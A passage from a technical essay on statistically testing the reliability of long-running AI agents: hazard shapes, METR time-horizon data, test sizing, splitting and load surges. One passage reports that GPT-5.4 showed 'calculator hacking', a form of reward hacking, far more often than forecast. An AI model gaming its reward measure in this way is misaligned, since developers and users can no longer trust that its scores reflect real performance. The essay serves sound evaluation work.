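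This experiment demonstrates the method well but is weak evidence about deployed agents. The task is artificial and the models are old. The agents were also told at each step how much of the 20 minutes had passed, so some late failures may be reactions to being told the time.

In some versions, agents could see how many of their peers had already taken the reward. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the average share of such peers, measured among the agents still waiting, could fall over time even though no agent could return a reward. This could happen because agents that had seen many peers give in were more likely to give in themselves and so leave the waiting group. The same kind of selection can distort an estimated hazard.

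### How a mix of tasks imitates a falling hazard

Suppose half of a system's tasks have a constant hazard of 0.01 per hour and the other half have a constant hazard of 1 per hour. Someone who pools all the runs will observe a hazard of

h(t) = (0.01e^(−0.01t) + e^(−t)) / (e^(−0.01t) + e^(−t)).

| Hours since the start | Pooled hazard per hour | Share of surviving runs that are on the safer tasks |
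|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.505 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.278 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.130 | 88% |
| 5 | 0.017 | 99% |

The pooled hazard falls by a factor of 30 in five hours, although each task's hazard stays constant. Runs on high-hazard tasks fail early, so a growing share of the remaining runs are on low-hazard tasks.

The pooled curve is still a correct forecast for customers with the same mix of tasks, and a run that has lasted five hours is likely to keep going. But this doesn't mean that running longer makes the agent more reliable. A failure-prone task has the same failure rate in the fifth hour as in the first, and if more customers with such tasks sign up, the old curve will understate the overall failure rate.

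When testers know which tasks are dangerous, they can analyse those tasks separately from the rest. Often they don't know, and then they cannot tell from the pooled curve alone whether the agent's hazard changes.

### The dispute over METR's curves

This problem is central to a dispute about METR's data, which relate an agent's success rate to the time each task takes a skilled human. In 2025, Ord treated this relation as a survival curve and proposed that the hazard is constant per minute of human time. He predicted that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's estimates were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which he considered close enough given the noise. He warned in a footnote that if some tasks are riskier per minute than others, the hazard for the whole collection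 will seem to fall as tasks get longer.

In a January blog post, Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to the data and found shape parameters below 1 for every model. The leading models had shapes between 0.6 and 0.9, and humans had a shape of about 0.37. He took this as a sign that agents which get through the early part of a task tend to keep succeeding, and that humans are better still at recovering from problems. But he cautioned that longer tasks in METR's collection are usually also harder, so the effects of length and difficulty can't be separated with this data.

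In February, Ord dropped his earlier assumption of a constant hazard and concluded that hazards probably fall as a task goes on. He was persuaded by the Weibull shape parameter, which was significantly below 1 for every AI model tested. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a Weibull curve fits any data at least as well as a constant hazard. Falling hazards would make agents better on very long tasks than he had predicted, and worse on short ones.

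The agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all attempted much the same tasks. A mix of easy and hard tasks that bends one model's curve should bend the others' too.

Comparing how well different curves fit the data cannot show whether the failure rate rises either. Hamilton compared the Weibull curve with METR's log-logistic curve, and each fit better for seven models. When METR tested several formulas on tasks left out of the fitting, these two again did about equally well. But their estimates differ greatly where there is little data. Ord notes that the Weibull estimate of the task length an agent completes 99% of the time is a twentieth of the log-logistic estimate.

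There is good evidence that METR's tasks vary in difficulty even when humans need the same time for them. METR typically runs each task eight times per model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that in 83% of these sets, every run succeeded or every run failed. They calculated that the figure would be about 60% if human time alone determined the chance of success.

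Tasks of the same length may vary greatly in difficulty. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeds 80% of the time on 21-minute tasks of typical difficulty for their length. For randomly chosen tasks, the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time falls to 0.8 minutes, because the hardest tasks lower the average so much. A statistician who works with METR commented on the post that part of this spread probably comes from tasks whose human completion times are only estimates.

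In November, Zhao proved that curves like Hamilton's cannot establish a falling hazard within tasks. Suppose that a task's cumulative hazard is Z(t/s)ᵏ, where Z is larger for harder tasks. For some distributions of difficulty, the average of exp(−Zu) over all tasks is exp(−uᵃ), where a is between 0 and 1 and gets smaller as the tasks become more varied. Setting u = (t/s)ᵏ gives

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵃᵏ).

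The pooled curve is also a Weibull curve, with shape ak instead of k. A pooled shape of 0.6 could come from equally hard tasks with a falling hazard (a = 1 and k = 0.6), from varied tasks with a constant hazard (a = 0.6 and k = 1), or from very varied tasks with a rising hazard (a = 0.3 and k = 2). In this model, the pooled shape is a lower limit on k. More data of the same kind would make the estimate of the curve more precise but would not distinguish between these explanations.

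The same holds for METR's log-logistic curve, S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50% horizon. Zhao shows that k can be any value from β upwards, so the curve alone can show that the hazard rises, if β is above 1, but never that it falls. β is above 1 when the published 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the published 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the ratio was almost exactly a quarter.

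### What repeated runs add

Zhao's second result is a way to estimate k by running each task more than once. In his model, a run on a task of length t succeeds with probability exp(−Z(t/s)ᵏ). The single-run curve S(t) is the average of this over all tasks of that length. If two runs of the same task are independent, the chance that both succeed is

exp(−Z(t/s)ᵏ)² = exp(−2Z(t/s)ᵏ).

The factor 2 can go inside the brackets, because 2(t/s)ᵏ = (2^(1/k) · t/s)ᵏ. Two successes on a task of length t are therefore exactly as likely as one success on an equally difficult task of length 2^(1/k) · t. If the mix of difficulties is the same at every length, this also holds for the averages. Writing S₂(t) for the share of pairs in which both runs succeed,

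S₂(t) = S(2^(1/k) · t).

On a log₂ scale, where each unit is a doubling of length, multiplying a length by 2^(1/k) adds 1/k. So the curve for two successes is the single-run curve shifted left by 1/k.

With a constant hazard, two one-hour runs are as risky as one two-hour run, so the shift is one doubling. With k = 2, the two short runs end before the more dangerous later period and are only as risky as one run of 1.41 hours, a shift of half a doubling. With k = 0.5, they go through the dangerous early period twice and are as risky as one four-hour run, a shift of two doublings.

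For example, suppose an agent succeeds on half of its one-hour tasks and has a log-logistic curve with β = 0.8. Two runs of the same one-hour task will both succeed 36% of the time if k is 1 and 43% of the time if k is 2, even though the single-run curve is the same in both cases.

Greater agreement between runs points to a rising hazard. Close agreement means that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty, and this variation flattens the pooled curve. If the observed curve is still fairly steep, success on each individual task must drop even more steeply with length, which requires a high k.

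Finding the direction doesn't require the Weibull form. If the average hazard so far, H(t)/t, never increases, then H(2t) is at most 2H(t). A single run would then have to be at least twice as long to accumulate as much hazard as two runs of length t, so the shift would be at least one doubling. A reliably smaller shift is evidence that the average hazard increases at some point.

### Zhao's reanalysis of METR's runs

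Zhao applied the method to METR's two public releases of individual run results, TH1.0 and the larger TH1.1. He focused on frontier models, which he defined as having a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. A 95% interval for 1/k that is entirely below 1 favours a rising hazard.

| Runs compared | Models favouring a rising hazard, TH1.0 | Models favouring a rising hazard, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
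| All pairs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| All pairs, only tasks timed by human baselines | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| All pairs, only tasks with estimated human times | not available | 0 of 6 |

The estimates are imprecise. For GPT-5, pairs from different batches give a k of about 3.3 in TH1.0 (interval 1.9 to 8) and about 2.2 in TH1.1 (interval 1.2 to 4.4). The two releases share 155 tasks and some runs, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. An interval wholly above 1 would have favoured a falling hazard. The main analyses produced no such interval, but as Zhao says, that doesn't rule out a falling hazard.

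The intervals no longer exclude a constant hazard when the analysis includes only tasks timed by human baselines, which is a serious weakness. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of METR's tasks have no valid human timing, so METR uses an expert's estimate for them. METR acknowledges that these include most of the longer tasks. Leaving them out removes much of the evidence about long tasks, which may explain the result.

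Reduced precision is probably not the whole explanation. Across all eligible models in TH1.1, the median estimate of 1/k was 0.66 with all tasks. It was higher for each group of tasks alone, at 0.78 for human-timed tasks and 0.98 for estimated tasks, although the last figure covers fewer models. This may be because short tasks are mostly human-timed and long ones mostly estimated. If estimated tasks are unusually hard for their stated length, combining the groups would make success drop more steeply with length than it does in either group. Zhao mentions changes in the mix of tasks as a possible cause but could not confirm it.

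Errors in the human times could also matter. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within a factor of about three of the true value, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. According to Zhao, purely random errors would either leave the estimated shift unchanged or make it too large, depending on how they arise, so they could hide a rising hazard but not create one.

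### What the reanalysis assumes

Repeated runs have to be independent. If an outage ruins several attempts, or a model gives nearly the same answers each time, runs will agree for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty, and the method will indicate a rising hazard too often. Zhao therefore also compared only runs from different batches at least an hour apart, which protects against a brief outage but not against a problem that affects all batches. He found no clear sign that runs in the same batch agreed more than others, but in simulations his check detected a correlation of 0.1 only 5% to 13% of the time. A correlation of about 0.26 would be enough to bring the most vulnerable frontier estimate in TH1.1 to a constant hazard.

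The method also treats a two-hour task as a one-hour task followed by another hour of similar work. If that were accurate, k would describe how the hazard changes during a run. But METR's long tasks differ from its short ones, and may need more difficult ideas from the first minute. A k above 1 could therefore mean either that agents deteriorate during a run or that difficulty grows faster than the time humans need, and METR's data fit both explanations.

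Nguyen and Fithian give a reason to doubt this assumption. They found that tasks taking humans between two and 30 minutes were nearly equally difficult for AI, while difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. If the extra 28 minutes of work add almost no risk, it's hard to see how a 30-minute task could be a two-minute task continued for longer. However, Zhao's results mostly hold when he drops tasks shorter than eight minutes, which removes part of this flat range.

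The analysis also assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length, and that METR did not repeat hard tasks more often than easy ones in a way that depends on length. Zhao's argument that avoids the Weibull form still assumes a log-logistic pooled success curve when he applies it to data. He also reports many intervals without correcting for the number of comparisons.

The pooled curves therefore no longer support Ord and Hamilton's case for a falling hazard, and Zhao's evidence somewhat favours a rising one. But Zhao's evidence depends too much on unverified assumptions for a test designer to rely on it, and METR measures how long tasks take humans, not how long the agent runs.

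### An experiment that could settle it

Testers still need many runs of the same task at each of several lengths. They could take an eight-hour programming project and define versions that end after one, two and four hours of the same work, each with its own check. For a customer-service agent, they could use one conversation script and stop it after 10, 20, 40 or 80 turns. Every run should start fresh, with instructions that don't reveal how long the task will be. Testers should spread the runs over several days so that one outage can't affect them all.

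If p(t) is the success rate on one task at length t, its cumulative hazard is −ln p(t). Under a Weibull hazard, doubling the length multiplies this by 2ᵏ, so

k = log₂(ln p(2t) / ln p(t)).

The task's difficulty cancels out if the tester does the calculation separately for each task. Averaging the success rates across tasks first brings back the earlier problem, as an invented example with two tasks shows.

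| | Success at one hour | Success at two hours | Estimated k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 98% | 92% | 2 |
| Hard task | 20% | 0.2% | 2 |
| Average of both | 59% | 46% | 0.55 |

The hazard rises on both tasks, but averaging them makes it appear to fall, with a shape parameter close to the values that Hamilton and Ord reported. The hard task would give a very uncertain estimate, because a tester would rarely see a success at two hours. The most informative tasks are those whose success rates stay well away from zero and 100% at several lengths.

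Mittal's tests with artificial chains of tool calls were fairly close to this design, but they apparently included too few runs at each length to estimate k well.

A company testing its own product may need fewer versions of each task than this, because it can log when each run first goes wrong. METR's public results show only whether a run succeeded at the end. With the time of the first error, the company can run the longest version of each task repeatedly and draw a separate Kaplan–Meier curve for each task. It should still run some shorter versions, in case the agent works differently when it can tell that a job is large.

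Even then, a rising hazard could mean that the later part of the task is harder. To find out, testers can give a fresh agent the project as it should look at hour four and let it do the second half. If fresh agents fail there as often as agents that have already worked for four hours, the rise comes from the harder material. If they fail less often, something that built up during the run is causing failures. Zhao also suggests planting errors, which would show whether earlier mistakes are the cause and how often the agent recovers from them.

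## Choosing the number and length of test runs

Estimating k requires failures, and a well-built system may not fail once during testing. Runs without failures still put an upper bound on the risk of failure. For runs as long as those tested, the bound is simple to calculate and doesn't depend on k. For longer runs, it depends very strongly on k, so the length of the test runs can matter more than their number.

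### The limit from clean runs

Suppose n independent runs of w hours all finish without a failure. Each survives with probability exp(−H(w)), so all of them survive with probability exp(−nH(w)). Setting this probability to 5% gives

H(w) = ln(20)/n ≈ 3.0/n.

This is the 95% upper limit on H(w). If the true value were any higher, more than 95% of such tests would contain a failure. Under a Weibull hazard, H grows in proportion to tᵏ, so the limit for a longer run of T hours is

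H(T) ≤ (3.0/n) · (T/w)ᵏ.

The chance of failing within T hours is then at most 1 − exp(−H(T)), using the limit for H(T).

The test runs also have to resemble real use. Runs on a single task can bound the risk for that task only, and a dozen runs on one server in one afternoon may provide little more evidence than a single run.

The furniture shop claims that at least 99.9% of conversations end without a critical failure. To support this at 95% confidence, it needs to test 2,995 conversations drawn from its normal mix and find no critical failures. At an average of eight minutes each, this takes about 400 hours. Only about 60 of the conversations would last more than half an hour. At the same confidence, those 60 show only that the failure rate for long conversations is below about 5%, which is 50 times the 0.1% allowed by the overall claim. To support the 99.9% claim for long conversations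 too, the shop has to test many more of them.

### Dividing 288 hours between short and long runs

A tester with 288 hours of operation could do 12 day-long runs or 288 one-hour runs. If all 12 day-long runs finish without a failure, H(24) is at most 0.25 and the chance of failing within a day is at most 22%, whatever k is. If all 288 one-hour runs finish without a failure, H(1) is at most 0.0104, but the upper limit on the chance of failing within a day depends on k. It is 5% if k is 0.5, 22% if k is 1 and over 99% if k is 2.

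The tester could also mix the two. If every run is clean, the limit is

H(T) ≤ 3.0 / (number of long runs + number of short runs × (w/T)ᵏ).

The table shows the resulting limits on the chance of failing within a day. The last column is for a system that cannot fail before hour six.

| Plan | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 | No failure before hour six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 day-long runs | 22% | 22% | 22% | 22% |
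| 9 day-long runs and 72 one-hour runs | 12% | 22% | 28% | 28% |
| 6 day-long runs and 144 one-hour runs | 8% | 22% | 38% | 39% |
| 288 one-hour runs | 5% | 22% | over 99% | no limit |

An hour of short runs counts for almost five times as much as an hour of long runs if k is 0.5, but only a 24th as much if k is 2. When k is unknown and could be above 1, using all the test time for full-length runs gives the lowest worst-case limit.

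Short runs can also cover more tasks, which the calculation leaves out. If 1% of tasks contain something that makes the agent fail immediately, 12 runs on different tasks have an 11% chance of including one, and 288 runs have a 94% chance. A reasonable compromise is to spend about a quarter of the hours on short runs. This raises the worst-case limit from 22% to 28% but covers 81 tasks instead of 12. The short runs should come first, so that testers can fix the early failures before starting the long runs.

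If the tester has good evidence that k is at most 1, the short runs are enough on their own.

### Sizing a test for a 5% target

Suppose a company wants to show, at 95% confidence, that at most 5% of day-long runs fail. H(24) must then be at most −ln 0.95, or 0.0513. With full-length runs, 3.0/n falls below this value at n = 59, which takes 1,416 hours. With one-hour runs, the number required is 3.0 × 24ᵏ/0.0513:

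| Hazard | Clean one-hour runs needed | Compared with 1,416 hours of full-length runs |
|---|---|---|
| Falling, k = 0.5 | 287 | About a fifth |
| Constant, k = 1 | 1,402 | About the same |
| Rising, k = 2 | about 33,600 | About 24 times as many |

When the hazard is constant, using short runs reduces the calendar time a test takes but not its total operating time. A company with enough machines can complete 1,402 one-hour runs in an hour, but a day-long run takes a day on any number of machines.

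A test that allows no failures often rejects good systems. A system that fails in 1% of day-long runs fails one-fifth as often as the target allows, but has only a 55% chance of completing 59 runs without a failure. The company could instead plan 93 full-length runs and allow up to one failure, which gives the same protection against a bad system. The good system would pass 76% of the time, but the test would take 2,232 hours.

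### What one failure changes

If none of the 12 day-long runs fails, the 95% upper limit on the chance that a run fails is 22%. One failure raises that limit to 34%. With 59 runs, one failure raises it from 5% to 7.8%.

Adding another 34 runs after one failure in the first 59 makes the test too lenient, even though one failure in 93 planned runs would have met the target. The extra runs give the system a second chance to pass, so a system that fails in exactly 5% of runs would pass 7.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The company can avoid this problem by deciding before testing how it will handle a failure. For example, it could start with 70 runs, accept the system if all are clean, and do another 30 if exactly one fails. If those 30 are clean, the system passes. Under this plan, the overall chance of accepting a system with a 5% failure rate stays just below 5%.

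The clean runs recorded before the fault was fixed came from the old version, and the fix may have introduced a new fault. Under the rule that Pan and colleagues propose, at least the tests of the affected parts have to start again. Deleting the failure from the record and continuing to count from 58 would treat the old version's clean runs as evidence about the repaired one.

A single failure provides very little information about k, but knowing its cause may help a lot in choosing the next tests. If an agent failed at hour 20 because its notes had grown too long, the next tests should start with long notes.

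### Claims beyond the reach of testing

The same formula shows that some claims are too strong to test. To support a claim of a constant failure rate of one per billion hours, a tester needs three billion hours without a failure, which would take about 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on a thousand.

Butler and Finelli made this argument about software for aircraft and other life-critical systems in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also rejected the idea of avoiding the problem by having several versions of the software check one another. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail independently, both would fail in the same hour only about once in 100 million hours. But a tester would have to show that they fail independently, which takes about as much testing as measuring the combined system directly.

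Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose a tester considers every constant failure rate equally plausible and then observes t hours without a failure. The chance that the system will run for another u hours without failing is t/(t + u). It has a 50% chance of lasting another t hours and about a 9% chance of lasting another 10t hours. A claim of much higher reliability must rely mainly on evidence from outside the test.

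The number of runs required seriously limits claims about catastrophic failures, but statistical testing is still worthwhile. The furniture shop can feasibly run 2,995 conversations. To show that at most one conversation in ten million discloses another customer's data, it would need to run about 30 million, and it would do better to restrict the agent's access to that data.

Evidence from earlier versions, the design or similar products can reduce the amount of testing needed. Hong and colleagues describe an example from self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles the cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Xingyu Zhao and colleagues (2019) added evidence from before the road tests, using *conservative Bayesian inference*. In this method, testers state only the part of their prior belief they can defend, then assume the least favourable details that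 fit it.

Suppose testers are 80% confident, before any full-length runs, that at most 1% of day-long runs fail. The least favourable case puts the failure chance at exactly 1% with probability 80%, and just above the 5% target with probability 20%. Each clean run multiplies the odds of the worse case by 0.95/0.99. After 38 clean runs, the testers can be 95% confident that the system meets the target. Starting from 90% confidence, they need only 19 runs, but starting from 50% they need 72, which is more than the 59 required without a prior. (The two calculations define confidence differently, so a weak prior can make the test longer.)

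The prior can mislead testers if it includes the assumption that the test should check. Testers who are 80% confident because thousands of one-hour runs went well have already assumed that the hazard doesn't rise with running time.

### Starting from saved late states

A tester can restore a run's saved state at hour 23 and observe only the last hour, but covering a whole day this way takes as much total running time as full-length runs. The tester needs one-hour pieces starting at each of the 24 hours, and n pieces for each hour add up to the same running time as n day-long runs. The pieces can run at the same time, which saves calendar time.

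Testers can reduce total running time only if they know when failures are most likely. If k is 2, the last hour contains 8.2% of the day's cumulative hazard, so 716 one-hour runs started from states saved at hour 23 would meet the 5% target if none failed. Those runs take about half of the 1,416 hours needed for full-length runs, but someone first has to produce the saved states. Restarting ten states 70 times each still tests only ten histories. If one in 20 long runs stores a note that later causes a failure, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten states contains such a note.

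Real use can supply many more states with almost no effort. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this for ChatGPT. The company takes conversations that users had with an earlier model, cuts each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and has the new model write the next reply. The share of replies showing a given kind of misbehaviour is the forecast rate for the new model.

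In tests on three model releases, the simulation's forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. For GPT-5.4, they were no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would stay the same. But they were closer than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half.

The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (gaming the measure that the developers trained the model to score well on). It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own conversations, so that any remaining error had to come from the test environment. The environment explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, using an older model's conversations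 would have caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5.

The result is encouraging for designers who want to reuse old states, but it applies to single replies in a chat product. An agent that works for another ten hours depends much more on files, credentials and tools, which are harder to restore. The new model might also have made different choices earlier and never reached the saved state.

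Testers can check for both problems with a few full-length runs. They save each run at several points, let the original continue, and start a restored copy alongside it. If the copies fail more or less often than the originals, or if their tool calls return different results, the restoration is incomplete. To check for differences between models, testers can compare the old model's states at hour 20 with those the new model reaches by itself.

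### Splitting runs that approach failure

*Splitting* concentrates testing on the runs that seem most likely to fail. The tester chooses a score that rises as failure approaches, such as the amount of memory in use, and sets several levels. When a run reaches the first level, the tester saves its state and starts several copies from there. The tester then does the same with each copy that reaches the next level. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) gives the probability of failure as the product of the probabilities of getting from each level to the next.

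Suppose one run in ten reaches the first level, one in ten of those reaches the second, and one in ten of those fails. The overall chance of failure is one in 1,000, so 300 ordinary runs would have a 74% chance of producing no failures. With splitting, the tester starts 100 runs, and about ten reach the first level. The tester then continues ten copies of each, and about ten of these 100 copies reach the second level. Continuing ten copies of each of those produces about ten failures, from roughly 300 partial runs in total.

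Making ten copies keeps the number of runs about the same at every stage. *A Splitting Method for SDE Terminal-Law Estimation* (2026) traces this advice to 1999 work by Glasserman and colleagues, which showed how the number of copies affects the amount of computation and the precision of the estimate. The ten failures are still less informative than ten independent ones, because several may come from copies of the same original run.

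The method depends on the score. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) notes that efficiency depends strongly on where the tester sets the levels. For delayed failures, the score must also account for time. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) notes that a score that ignores timers doesn't work when the rare event depends on timing. For example, an agent whose credential expires at hour 20 may appear to work normally at hour 19, so the score has to include the credential's age.

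Some failures have no obvious score. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose combined tool calls delete important data. The data is either deleted or intact, with no intermediate state to measure. The ideal score would be the probability that the run will eventually fail, but calculating it means solving the original problem.

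Splitting works better when the bad behaviour comes in degrees. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used it to find prompts that make language models produce extremely long or repetitive replies. They scored each reply by its length or repetitiveness and searched for new prompts near those with the highest scores. They could estimate the probability of severe cases with as few as 200 evaluations and without access to the model's internals. They used a second language model to build an artificial distribution of prompts, and they warn against interpreting the results as rates in real use. They also split over prompts, not over running time, so the study doesn't show that splitting works for long agent runs.

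If no copy reaches the next level, the estimate is zero, which means only that the test could not measure the probability. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a method for comparing estimators. The method handles such zeros and can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates, since an underestimate can hide a real failure mode.

To check the score, testers can calculate it throughout a few full-length runs. The share of runs that reach each level should match the estimate from splitting. If a run fails without first passing through the upper levels, the score does not reflect that route to failure and the estimate is too low.

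### Raising the stress

Engineers often test products under harsher conditions than customers will put them through, so that failures appear sooner. Hong and colleagues describe how this *accelerated testing* could work for AI. Testers can use the system more intensively, for example by driving a car 200 miles a day instead of 20. They can also give it harder inputs, such as pictures of identical twins for face recognition, or inject errors.

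A running system can age even though its code doesn't, and testers can sometimes accelerate that ageing. The Patriot's clock error, for example, grew with every hour of operation, and a tester could have produced the hundredth hour's error immediately by setting the counter forward. Hong and colleagues doubt that testers can accelerate ageing in software, because software usually doesn't age, but that reason applies only to the code.

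The tester converts the results to normal conditions using an *acceleration factor*, A, the number of normal hours that each hour under stress represents. The furniture shop's server normally handles 500 conversations an hour and restarts after about 84,000. At 1,800 an hour, which it handles at busy times, it reaches 84,000 in 47 hours instead of a week, so A is 3.6.

This is correct if the server leaks memory with every conversation. If instead a background program leaks memory every hour, A is 1 and the test covers only 47 of the week's 168 hours. In a Weibull model, the cumulative hazard is proportional to Aᵏ, so if k is 2, using twice the correct A makes the risk appear to be a quarter of its true value. Raising the rate further could also overload the server and cause failures unrelated to the leak.

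Failure rates measured on harder inputs need a similar conversion. If an agent mishandles 2% of difficult refund requests, and such requests make up 1% of conversations, they cause failures in 0.02% of conversations. The calculation requires the true share of difficult requests and does not include failures on easy ones.

The shop can check the factor with a few full-length runs at normal stress, even if none of them fails, by plotting memory use against conversations served in both the fast and the normal test. If the lines coincide, the leak depends on the number of conversations and the factor is sound. If memory rises faster per conversation in the normal test, part of the leak depends on running time.

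### Multiplying the reliability of steps

Another shortcut is to multiply the success rates of single steps, as in the per-step model. This assumes a constant hazard, so it has the same weakness as projecting from one-hour runs. At a success rate of 99.9% per step, the predicted chance of completing 500 steps is 61%. But if the rate falls to 99.5% per step for the last 250 steps, the chance is 22%.

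Multiplying error rates is even riskier when one agent checks another. If an agent makes a serious mistake in 1% of cases and a checker misses 10% of mistakes, multiplying gives an undetected mistake in 0.1% of cases. But if both use the same model, the checker may miss exactly the mistakes that the first agent makes, and the true figure could approach 1%. Pan and colleagues advise against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence that they fail independently, and cite experiments in which agents based on the same model often failed together.

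Testers can check the product by examining the steps in a few full-length runs. A dozen runs of 500 steps contain 6,000 steps, enough to see whether late steps go wrong more often than early ones and whether one error makes another more likely. The test of a checker is how often it catches mistakes the first agent actually made, rather than mistakes the testers invented.

### Forecasting from the worst queries

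A model may handle a thousand requests safely and still fail in the next million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to forecast such failures from a small test. A model can give different replies to the same query, so each query has its own probability of producing a harmful reply, even if the tester saw a harmless one.

Let Q(n) be the level that this probability exceeds in only one of every n queries. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large n,

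−ln Q(n) = C · n^(−c),

where C and c are constants that they estimate from the ten most dangerous queries in the test. Each tenfold increase in n then shrinks −ln Q(n) by the same factor. Suppose the harmful probability exceeds one in a million for one query in 100, and one in 10,000 for one query in 1,000. Between these two, −ln Q(n) falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. Another fall of a third gives 6.1 for one query in 10,000, which is a probability of about one in 460. For one query in 100,000, it is about one in 60.

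When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. They tested the method on up to about a thousand times as many queries as the forecast was based on. The method assumes that the queries after release resemble those in the test. A forecast based on ten queries can also change substantially if one of them changes.

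The method also requires the probability that each query produces a harmful reply, which takes many samples to measure when it is small. Jones and colleagues mostly substituted the probability of one specific harmful reply. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used *importance sampling* to measure the probability of any harmful reply. They altered the model to make it less safe, sampled replies from the altered version, and weighted each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than querying the original model repeatedly.

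The results also show that rewording a request while keeping its meaning could change the chance of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. A forecast based on one set of test queries may therefore not apply to customers who phrase their requests differently.

None of this yet solves the problem of long runs, because Jones and colleagues forecast what happens as the number of queries grows, not as each conversation gets longer. If every test query starts a new conversation, the forecast for a million queries covers only a million new conversations. Testers could use conversations saved at a late stage as the queries, but they would then be relying on two shortcuts at once, the saved conversations and the forecast.

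Importance sampling also becomes less reliable as runs get longer, because a run's weight is the product of the weights of all its tokens. If the two models differ by 1% per token in the same direction, the weight after 1,000 tokens is about 21,000, and a few samples can dominate the estimate. Yang and colleagues address this by training the altered model to stay close to the original. They estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion, but with small models and events they could verify independently. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies, from models that don't reason before answering. Both methods require access to the model's parameters, which most companies that build on a commercial model don't have.

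Full-length runs can test the forecast. The tester fits the curve to early turns, predicts the failure rate at late turns, and compares the prediction with the rate observed at late turns in real conversations. A large gap would mean that the conversation's age adds a risk absent from the early queries.

### How much a few full-length runs can reveal

A few full-length runs are much better at exposing a bad shortcut than at confirming a good one. Suppose a shortcut predicts that 1% of day-long runs will fail. If two of 12 full-length runs fail, the prediction is almost certainly wrong, because at a 1% failure rate there is only a 0.6% chance of seeing at least two failures. But if all 12 succeed, the true failure rate could still be 10%, since a system that fails that often has a 28% chance of passing all 12.

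Testers should compare a shortcut with full-length runs on more than the number of failures. Memory use, context length, stored notes and step errors can be measured every hour, and a shortcut that mispredicts them is unlikely to predict the failure rate accurately. Writing down the shortcut's predictions before the full-length runs begin also helps, because it is easy to find a reason afterwards why a particular failure should not count.

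Hong and colleagues report that Fremont and colleagues (2020) repeated simulated tests of self-driving cars on a real track. Of the tests that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track, but only 62.5% of those that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track. A designer can use these two figures to correct a simulated failure rate. If 10% of simulated tests are unsafe, the expected rate on the track is 0.1 × 62.5% + 0.9 × 6.7%, or about 12%, and almost half of those failures would come from tests that were safe in simulation.

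## Adding load, surges and recovery time to the test

Runs without failures put an upper bound on the risk of failure only at the load tested. To find out whether a brief overload can do lasting damage, testers have to overload the system, remove the extra load and check whether service recovers.

### The sequence

The first step is to measure capacity, the highest rate of incoming work that the system can sustain. Zhang and Wang turned retries off and raised the call rate by 50% every five minutes until the server's queue kept growing. At 3.388 calls a second, the queue grew by 0.605 calls a second, so the server was handling about 2.78 calls a second.

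Five-minute steps suit single calls that take a few seconds, but agent sessions last for minutes. The larger model that Huang and Liu tested looked healthy for 15 minutes at a load it could not sustain. For agents, each step should therefore last several session lengths, and a load counts as sustained only if the number of open sessions has stopped rising. The cache must also be warm, meaning it already holds the text of the open sessions. If it is cold, the server has to recompute everything, so testers will measure a much lower capacity and choose base loads that are too low.

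Next, testers choose several base loads below capacity, including the load at the busiest hour, and hold each one until response times and the number of open sessions level off. They then apply a surge of stated size and length, return to the same base load, and keep monitoring the system.

How long they watch depends on the backlog. Let p be the surge rate and b the base load, both as multiples of capacity, and let d be the length of the surge. The surge leaves (p − 1)d of unfinished work, which a healthy server clears with its spare capacity, 1 − b:

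drain time = (p − 1)d / (1 − b).

For Zhang and Wang's surge, the estimated recovery time is 1.7 × 107/0.4, or about 455 seconds. They watched for 720 seconds, and without retries the server recovered after 480 to 540 seconds. A tester who stopped watching after five minutes would have reported a normal recovery as a lasting failure.

The drain time is only the minimum time to keep watching after a surge. For Huang and Liu's main experiment it is about 12 minutes, and they watched for 70. When they gave the cache extra memory, the collapses began 20 to 40 minutes after the surge ended.

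Suppose the furniture shop measures a capacity of 3,000 conversations an hour. The table gives the expected drain time after a 20-minute surge.

| Base load per hour | Surge to 4,000 per hour | Surge to 5,000 per hour | Surge to 7,000 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
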